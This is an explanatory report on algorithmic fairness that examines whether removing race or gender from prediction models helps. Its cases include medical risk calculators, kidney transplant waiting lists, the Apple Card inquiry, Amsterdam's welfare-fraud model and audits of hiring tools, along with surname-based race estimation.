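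Whether the more equal result is also better depends on whether the labels are accurate. If women's past pay was unfairly low, leaving out gender removes part of an undeserved penalty. If the labels are accurate, leaving it out may mean selecting people who are less likely to succeed. A model's accuracy can't show which case applies, because researchers measure it against the same labels. Favier and Calders (2025) argue in *From Implicit to Explicit Assumptions* that it may be difficult to choose the right model without stating assumptions about the bias in the data.

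The answer can also depend on the measure of fairness. Leaving out gender may bring selection rates closer together while making scores less well calibrated for women and men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* criticises gender-blind risk scores for poor calibration, since they overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Höltgen and Oliver instead judge their models by how close the selection rates are.

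An organisation can test on its own data whether leaving an attribute out makes outcomes more or less equal. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes scoring how evenly a model's errors fall across groups, then retraining the model without one feature and scoring it again. If the score rises, removing the feature has made the model fairer by that measure. A significance test then checks whether a disparity between the groups remains.

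The table sets out how each condition affects a disadvantaged group, other things being equal.

| Condition | Leaving the attribute out tends to help when | Leaving the attribute out tends to hurt when |
|---|---|---|
| The group's results, compared with others who have the same inputs | They are worse, as with women's incomes at the same level of education | They are better, as with group B's success at the same test score |
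| Use of the prediction | The attribute moves members away from the benefit, as when a low predicted chance of work rules out training | The attribute moves members towards the benefit, as when training goes to those at highest risk |
| Labels | They understate what members can do | They are accurate, and the attribute helps to correct biased inputs |
| Model type | One fixed penalty exaggerates the group difference near the cut-off | The aware model can learn that an input means something different for each group |
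| Proxies | They are weak, so little of an unfair penalty survives | They are weak, so little of a useful correction survives |
| Fairness measure | The aim is similar selection rates, and the attribute lowers the group's rate | The aim is calibrated scores for each group |

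## What happens when race is removed from medical risk models?

Medicine is a useful test of unawareness because many of the calculators doctors use included race as an explicit input, and some institutions have since removed it. Researchers can therefore compare the same tool with and without race. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five devices and five laboratory results for which race or ethnicity still played some part.

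By May 2026, medical societies had taken race out of their equations for lung function, kidney function, heart disease risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026). Two societies refused to remove it from their calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures because they thought the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that more specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools.

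### The case for removal

A race adjustment can delay care, as the old kidney equation did. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate, called eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail, so raising it can make kidney disease look less advanced. Until 2021, the standard equation raised eGFR by about 16% to 21% for Black patients (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

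In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. If a Black patient's eGFR was 18, the race adjustment raised it by 16% to about 21, so the patient didn't qualify, although a white patient with the same blood test result, age and sex did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) explains that the adjustment came from a few small studies and a false theory about creatinine. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021), Zelnick, Leca and colleagues followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that the common estimates matched directly measured kidney function poorly, and that patients reached the transplant threshold sooner without the race adjustment.

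Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that many race adjustments could direct attention and resources towards white patients. They urged doctors to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism justified each adjustment. Other critics stress that race is a social category, not a biological one, a reason the task force on the kidney equation also gave. Race adjustments also raise a practical problem. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to guess a patient's race, or ask, at the end of a visit to complete a heart-risk calculation.

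Jones told The Markup that many of these adjustments were meant to help Black patients, but that nobody checked carefully enough how they worked in practice.

### The case against removal

The economist Charles Manski replied to Vyas and colleagues in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022). His argument is a medical version of the general case for accurate predictions, and runs roughly as follows:

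1. Among patients who share the same recorded facts, the doctor should choose the care that gives the best average result.
2. Dividing those patients further by race can't force a worse choice, because the doctor can still treat everyone alike.
3. If risk differs enough by race to change the best treatment for some patients, dividing them improves the average result.

Removing race therefore can't help patients, and it harms them whenever it changes which decision looks best. Manski also rejects the demand that a predictor have a known causal mechanism. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to predict a woman's risk without knowing how much of the link comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings, and he sees no reason to treat race differently.

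The argument depends on accurate risk estimates, which the kidney equation did not provide. It also assumes that the model predicts the right outcome. Manski accepts that some models don't, such as the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. The argument further assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's, which is false when patients compete for organs. His conclusion that removing race would harm patients of all races goes further than his proof, which doesn't establish how many decisions would change or how much those changes would matter.

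He also considered the objection that patients take offence at the use of race, but knew of no research on how many do. Surveys have since provided some. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 75.3% of 994 adults in 43 countries were comfortable with race or ethnicity in clinical calculators, and 12.8% thought doctors should never use it. In a nationally representative American survey of 1,750 adults, 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. Doctors may be less keen on using race, at least in lung tests. Of 66 American lung specialists, 64% preferred race-averaged equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones.

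### Predicting whether cancer will return

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing race in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. They used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at a large health system in Southern California. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

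The researchers built four models. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let race change the effect of every input, and the fourth used a separate model for each group. A hospital could use such a model to decide who needs intensive follow-up, and the researchers set the cut-off for this at a 5% risk of recurrence.

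Including race improved the model's calibration for Black patients. A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as actual risks. Without race, the slope for Black patients was 1.51, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. With race, the slope was 1.09.

The effect on decisions was more mixed. The table compares the model without race to the simpler model that includes it. "Missed recurrences" is the share of patients with returning cancer whom the model put below the cut-off. "False alarms" is the share of the other patients whom it put above the cut-off. Net benefit combines the two as a percentage of the best possible result. At a 5% cut-off, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 false alarms.

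| Patients | Missed recurrences (without → with race) | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |
| All | 7.2% → 7.3% | 68.2% → 69.9% | 65.4% → 64.6% |

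Including race cut missed recurrences in every minority group but more than doubled them among white patients. Multiplying each group's size by its recurrence rate gives rough head counts. The model with race caught about three more recurrences among Hispanic patients, one more among Black patients and five more among Asian patients, but it missed about ten more among white patients, so the total number of misses did not fall.

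It also widened the gap in false alarm rates between the best and worst groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Net benefit rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for white and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, giving everyone intensive follow-up would have scored 67.5%, higher than any of the models.

The abstract's conclusion is more favourable to including race than these results are. It reports that including race improved fairness on several measures, but omits the wider gap in false alarms and the fall in net benefit. One of the improvements was a smaller gap in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. That gap shrank mainly because the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76, while no other group's AUC rose.

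The more elaborate models did not solve the problem. Separate models for each group nearly equalised the rate of missed recurrences, at 8.3% to 9.5%, but largely by missing more among white patients. The gap in false alarms also grew to 24.1 percentage points. Khor and colleagues suspect that the minority groups were too small for these models to learn from. The small numbers also make the main comparison uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed recurrences among Hispanic patients was 6.0% to 18.6% without race in the model and 3.9% to 14.9% with it.

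### Screening for diabetes

Even a badly calibrated model can lead to mostly sensible decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using American health survey data on about 18,000 adults to predict diabetes from age and body-mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. Under the guidance they followed, people benefit from screening if their risk is above about 1.5%.

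Without race, the predictions were too low for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and too high for white patients. About 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes. Adding family history, income, insurance and other facts did not remove the errors. Yet 84% of Asian patients, 93% of white patients, 96% of Hispanic patients and 97% of Black patients got the same recommendation with or without race in the model. Most people's risk was far enough from the cut-off that correcting the prediction did not change the recommendation.

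The people whose recommendation did change had less at stake than the errors suggest. Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening at 1 unit and the benefit of finding a case of diabetes at 70 units. The expected gain from screening someone with risk p is then

70p − 1

This is zero when p is 1/70 (about 1.4%), which they call the point of indifference. The table applies the formula with a screening cost of $100, which includes time off work.

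| Actual risk | Expected gain from screening |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | −$9 |
| 1.4% | about $0 |
| 2% | $40 |
| 6% | $320 |

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical patients whose risk is predicted by a model that omits race. The model predicts a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient whose actual risk is close to 2%, so it wrongly advises against screening, at an expected cost of up to $40. It predicts a 1.9% risk for a 40-year-old white patient whose actual risk is 1.3%, so it recommends a test with an expected loss of $9.

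Coots and colleagues estimated that including race gained patients about $1.50 each on average. The average was nearly $8 for Asian patients, $1.60 for white patients and a few cents for Black and Hispanic patients. Only 16% of Asian patients got a different recommendation, though, so the average gain among those patients was nearly $50. The total gain across a whole country could also be large.

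If there were only enough tests for the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off for testing would be a risk of about 6%. A patient whom the model wrongly placed just below it would lose a test worth about $320. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would then benefit minority patients about ten times as much as when tests aren't scarce. But because the number of tests would be fixed, some of that gain would come from tests that other patients would otherwise have received.

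### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

The same researchers extended the method to three other diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025). In the table, one unit of net benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has, or would develop, the disease. The baseline is the net benefit of using the model without race, compared with doing nothing.

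| Decision | Risk cut-off | Same recommendation with and without race | Baseline per 10,000 people | Gain from including race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from including race in the model. The gains were larger under rationing. If only people with a heart disease risk above 12%, about the riskiest quarter, could get statins, including race would give Black patients about 80 extra units per 10,000, on top of a baseline of 533. Without race, the model underestimated their risk and gave some of them too low a priority for statins.

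The researchers assumed that the existing models with race were accurate, and produced the versions without race by averaging each person's predictions over the racial groups. This design could measure what is lost by removing race, but it could not detect cases where removing it corrects a mistake, as in the kidney equation. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that including race could make predictions worse if the labels are biased, as when doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group.

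Averaging also differs from what medical societies do when they build a new model. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's race-free heart calculator, can use a patient's zip code to estimate social deprivation, as *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine* notes. Better social information might recover some of the lost accuracy. But a zip code is also a proxy for race, and patients may not prefer it to race. In the 43-country survey that Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe, only 47.1% of respondents were comfortable with postcodes in clinical calculators, far fewer than were comfortable with race.

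### Kidney waiting lists

The strongest evidence on removing race comes from kidney transplants. In July 2022 the American transplant system barred hospitals from using the race-adjusted equation. The ban did not help Black patients already on the list, who had joined it later than they should have. From January 2023, hospitals therefore had to search these patients' old test results for an eGFR that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. If they found one, they backdated the patient's waiting time to the date of that test, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry.

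Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy in 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly, at the same pace as among other candidates. Of those who received credit, 7,484 got a kidney during the study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

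The transplant rate for other candidates changed by 0.6 per 1,000 listings, which was not statistically significant. An editorial published with the study took this as evidence that gains for Black patients need not come at others' expense. Khazanchi was more cautious, telling Oza that more kidneys may have become available in those years. With a fixed supply, moving some people up the queue would have made others wait longer.

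Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some had no early test results because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had results at a different hospital. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 Black patients who were eligible for a review. Of these, 109 received credit, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and nine had died. The policy therefore gave the most help to patients who already had regular medical care.

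Local changes affected fewer people. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from four clinical tools. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list after the switch to the race-free kidney equation.

The new equation also has errors. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which leaving out race made equations underestimate kidney function more for Black patients than for white patients. That error helps someone hoping to join a transplant list, but it could also lead doctors to overstate how ill a patient is.

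### Lung function

Lung tests work differently, because doctors compare a patient's result with the result expected of a healthy person. The patient blows into a machine that measures how much air comes out in one second. An equation predicts the healthy result from age, sex and height, and until recently often from race too. In 2012 an international group published separate predictions for several racial groups. In 2022 it published a single set that gave four groups equal weight, and American and European lung societies now recommend this race-averaged version for everyone.

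In an example with invented figures, the race-specific equation predicts 3.0 litres for a healthy Black man and 3.5 litres for a healthy white man of the same age and height, while the race-averaged equation predicts 3.3 litres for both. A result below 80% of the prediction counts as impaired.

| Equation | Black man who blows 2.6 litres | White man who blows 2.7 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Race-specific | 87% (normal) | 77% (impaired) |
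| Race-averaged | 79% (impaired) | 82% (normal) |

Whether this helps the Black man depends on why he took the test. A diagnosis may bring him treatment, disability payments or priority for a lung transplant. It may also disqualify him from surgery for lung cancer or from work as a firefighter. The effects on the white man are the opposite. In 1978 the American safety standard for cotton dust required a race adjustment to prevent discrimination against Black job applicants.

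When each man's result is compared with a prediction for his own racial group, the scores don't correlate with race. Removing race from the equation gives everyone the same prediction, so the groups' average scores differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that the race-averaged score is still better for medical care, because a given score then implies about the same risk of death for Black and white patients. This property resembles calibration, and as with loans, it conflicts with equal selection rates. A hospital that wants to predict risk could therefore reasonably want a different equation from a fire service, which might want to select applicants at equal rates.

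They also argue that the new equation still makes assumptions about race. It moves the prediction for Black adults 62% of the way towards the prediction for white adults. In effect, it treats 62% of the difference in lung function as the result of harmful conditions, such as pollution, and the rest as healthy variation. An earlier study by the same researchers attributed only 26.3% of the difference to social conditions. For Asian adults the figures were 39% and 6.6%. If the lower estimates are right, the new equation overcorrects and will label some healthy people as impaired.

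Comparing how well the race-specific and race-averaged equations predict illness isn't enough to choose between them, because an equation can be good at predicting death and still be a poor guide to whether someone's lungs are healthy. Other researchers found the two equations about equally accurate across 11 health outcomes, which suggests that removing race did little harm but brought little improvement. Adibi and Sadatsafavi then tried a deliberately absurd equation that predicts the same healthy result for every adult, whatever their age, sex or height. It predicted death within ten years much better than either real equation, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the race-averaged version and 0.60 for the race-specific one. This is probably because old people have weaker lungs and are more likely to die, and a score that doesn't adjust for age reflects this.

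### Keeping race in the records

Transplant hospitals no longer use race to estimate kidney function, but they needed to know which candidates were Black to repair the damage from the old equation. Khor and colleagues also needed each patient's race to find that the model that omitted race missed more recurrences in minority groups.

Records of patients' race are often incomplete, and some are disappearing. In *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (2026), Ahmed notes that the National Inpatient Sample, a database representing over 33 million American hospital stays a year, dropped its race field from the 2023 release. Researchers who use it to build surgical risk models can no longer check directly whether those models work equally well for Black and white patients.

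## Can an audit find bias without knowing who belongs to which group?

An audit can detect some kinds of bias without knowing anyone's group, but it can't measure gaps between groups in selection rates or error rates, because both are calculated separately for each group. In the earlier notation, A is the sensitive attribute, Y the outcome and Ŷ the model's decision. The selection rate of group a is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), the probability that a member gets a favourable decision. In lending, one error rate is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a), the probability that a member who would repay is refused. Records of inputs, decisions and outcomes contain everything in these formulas except A, so the same records can be consistent with very different gaps.

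The invented lender approved 120 of its 200 applicants. Suppose it knew that each group had 100 members, but not who belonged to which. The approvals could be 60 from each group, with no gap. They could also include all 100 members of Group 1 and 20 of Group 2, a gap of 80 points, or the reverse. The records keep the possible gap small only when nearly everyone gets the same decision. If the lender had approved 196 of the 200, the gap could be at most 4 points. An auditor can also narrow the range by estimating people's groups from their names and addresses, though the estimates add errors.

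This is an argument for giving the attribute to an auditor, not to the model. A lender can keep applicants' race in a separate file that the model never reads and match it to the decisions afterwards.

### A health programme that left out race

The health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were did not use race, and researchers discovered its bias only because a hospital had recorded race separately. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied how the hospital used it to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. By industry estimates, American health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million people a year.

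The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

To find the bias, the researchers needed both race records and a measure of health other than cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059, so the scores were roughly calibrated for cost. An auditor who compared predictions only with actual costs would have passed the algorithm, even with race records. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they faced more barriers to care.

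They then simulated a correction by swapping white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A usable model can't match the simulation, which relied on how ill patients turned out to be. The researchers therefore trained new models on different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients above the 97th percentile were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, 26.7% were. The researchers needed race data for the audit, but they achieved this improvement by changing the label, without giving any of the models race as an input.

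Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

### The Apple Card accusation

Data on a sensitive attribute can also help clear a company of bias. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they shared their assets and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status when they applied.

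The bank's reply could not settle the matter, since a model that never receives gender can still use proxies for it. Stories about couples could not settle it either. *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019) reports that Wieczner had a higher limit than her husband, $20,000 to his $7,500, though their credit scores were almost identical.

The New York State Department of Financial Services examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no unlawful discrimination. In many of the couples who complained, the spouses had different credit histories. In some, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

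The regulator used regression, which can test whether sex still predicts a decision once credit score, income and similar facts are held equal. This is a narrower question than whether women got less credit overall. If women had shorter credit histories because their husbands held the main accounts, the regression would adjust for that as a legitimate difference. The report acknowledges that lawful inputs such as income and credit history can reflect past discrimination, but it gives no overall approval rates for men and women. It also doesn't explain how the regulator established each applicant's sex, which the bank said it did not know. The regulator may have had to estimate it.

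### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam audited a model called Smart Check before and during its use on real people. The model scored welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate for errors or fraud. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a mistaken flag could do harm even if the city later paid the benefit.

The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes and other likely proxies, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, whose results could reflect caseworkers' biases.

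The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and detailed test results. The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, with figures from the newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
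| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

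To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among applications that had not. The retrained model still used the same 15 inputs, so it remained unaware by the formal definition, although the city needed nationality to train it. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city reported in the model's public entry, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

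In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a live pilot. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November.

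Leaving out the sensitive inputs had not made the model fair, and the city could see this only because it knew applicants' nationality and gender. The pilot also shows that a model that passes an audit on old cases may still be biased on new ones. Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed.

The audit covered only the groups the city had thought to check. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city told journalists that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women.

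After stopping the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. It had tested them in the same way and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Lighthouse Reports carried out its own analysis without receiving anyone's personal records, because the city ran the tests and returned only totals.

### Testing with invented applicants

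An auditor can test for bias without knowing anyone's real attributes by inventing the applicants. The usual method is to send applications that match except for a name or a stated gender, and compare the responses. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study of this kind in the United States. Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names at 7% of positions.

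Kusner and Loftus recommend such tests in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If an online doctor gives the same advice to two patients with different names, the name is not a source of bias. But Kusner and Loftus warn that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so the tests can underestimate discrimination.

An unaware model that takes its inputs from a table will always pass a paired test in which the auditor changes only the sensitive attribute. Race was not among the health-care algorithm's inputs, so two patients whose records differed only in race would have received the same score. The test would have found no bias, even though the programme disadvantaged Black patients. Paired tests are more informative when the decision-maker has the person's name, as a recruiter or a language model reading a CV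 does.

Some assessments are hard to test with invented people. The hiring company pymetrics, whose tools Bommasani and colleagues studied, asks applicants to play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. An auditor has no name to swap and can't easily invent a Black and a white applicant who play identically. Obermeyer and colleagues add that tests from outside an organisation can document a disparity but seldom explain it. They could trace the health-care bias to the label because they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and outcomes.

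An auditor with real records but no group data can still check whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. Bommasani and colleagues tracked applicants by ID number and found that, of those who applied to ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. A result like this shows a problem for those individuals, but it doesn't show whether most of them belong to one group.

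### Small groups

Even an auditor who knows everyone's group may not get a clear answer. If a lender approves a share p of n people, the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves that share, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 people and a 30% approval rate, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%. For the gap between two such groups, the standard error is about 6.5 points and the margin of error nearly 13, so an audit would often miss a true gap of 10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

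The test that Bommasani and colleagues applied, from American employment guidance, allows for chance. A group suffers "adverse impact" only if its selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, with an overall rate of p, the difference is significant if

z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

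is at least 1.96. Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 applicants from Group 1 and 20 of 100 from Group 2. Group 2's rate is only 67% of Group 1's, but z is 1.6, so the employer passes. If it selects 60 of 200 and 40 of 200, the rates are the same but z is 2.3, and it fails.

The same arithmetic is a reason for some caution about Amsterdam's pilot. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The gap of 3.3 points would have a z of about 1.8, just short of significance. These group sizes and rates are assumptions, but the example shows that 1,600 applications are not many for detecting a gap of this size.

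Checking combinations of attributes makes the problem worse. If 10% of 1,000 applicants are Black, half of those are women and a fifth of the women are over 50, the auditor has only ten Black women over 50 to study. If their approval rate is 30%, the standard error of that rate is about 14 percentage points.

### Gaps that averages hide

Combining data from many jobs gives an auditor larger groups, but it can also hide bias. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the tool recommends 50% of both groups overall, and the audit finds no bias. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, uses a similar example in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

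The pymetrics data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, at least 50 current employees played the company's games, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The models used only game data, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate was 90% of the white rate, above the 80% threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics reached the same result.

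Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

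Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms by chance. The researchers therefore used a stricter standard, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have found adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions.

Grouping positions by occupation also hid adverse impact. For management jobs as a whole, Black applicants were selected at 87% of the rate of the most-selected group, but about 15% of the individual positions showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately, which is also how American employment guidance treats discrimination.

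Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers didn't know how well applicants would have done the jobs, whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well, or whom employers eventually hired. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, instead follows candidates through several stages of recruitment to distinguish a tool's behaviour from the results of the whole process.

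About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because the missing data forced them to exclude many positions and kept them from counting many of the people affected. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect demographic data from their applicants. The researchers worry that findings like theirs will discourage companies from collecting or sharing it.

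## How well does estimated group membership replace asking people?

Estimates of race from names and addresses can describe the racial makeup of a large population fairly well, but they are much less reliable for measuring gaps between groups. They are wrong more often for some groups than for others, and the errors can be correlated with the decisions being audited. An auditor who uses them may therefore overestimate or underestimate a gap, often without knowing which.

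### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American lenders generally can't ask for an applicant's race except on mortgage applications, so regulators have estimated it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study health care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Researchers also use BISG where voter records omit race, as in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles.

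BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a person's surname, which the Census Bureau publishes for common names, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the share of all members of a racial group who live in that place. Dividing each group's product by the sum of the products for all groups gives that group's probability.

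Suppose a country has only Black and white residents, and white residents outnumber Black residents six to one. Of the people with a certain surname, 40% are Black. A person with this surname lives in a neighbourhood with equal numbers of Black and white residents. The neighbourhood has 6 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents.

| | P(race given surname) | P(place given race) | Product | Probability |
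|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.4 | 0.0006 | 0.00024 | 80% |
| White | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 20% |

The formula assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race, or P(place | race, surname) = P(place | race). In the example, Black people with this surname must be as likely as other Black people to live in the neighbourhood. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that this assumption often fails, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near each other. A newer version, BIFSG, adds first names and makes the same assumption about them. The census tables also omit surnames with fewer than 100 holders. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) fills this gap with predictions learned from the names in the tables.

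### Who gets the wrong label

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to assign each person to their most likely group. *STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voter records, but the rate varies greatly by group. Xin and colleagues compared BIFSG labels with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Their counts imply that the label was right for 91% of white voters but only 65% of Black voters. The method labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

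Estimating race from surnames also produces more errors for some women. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter records from six states and found that BIFSG correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women. Much of the difference came from women who shared the surname of a partner of another race. Among Asian women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with such a partner, BIFSG correctly classified 13.5%. Using their earlier surname raised this to 40.1%.

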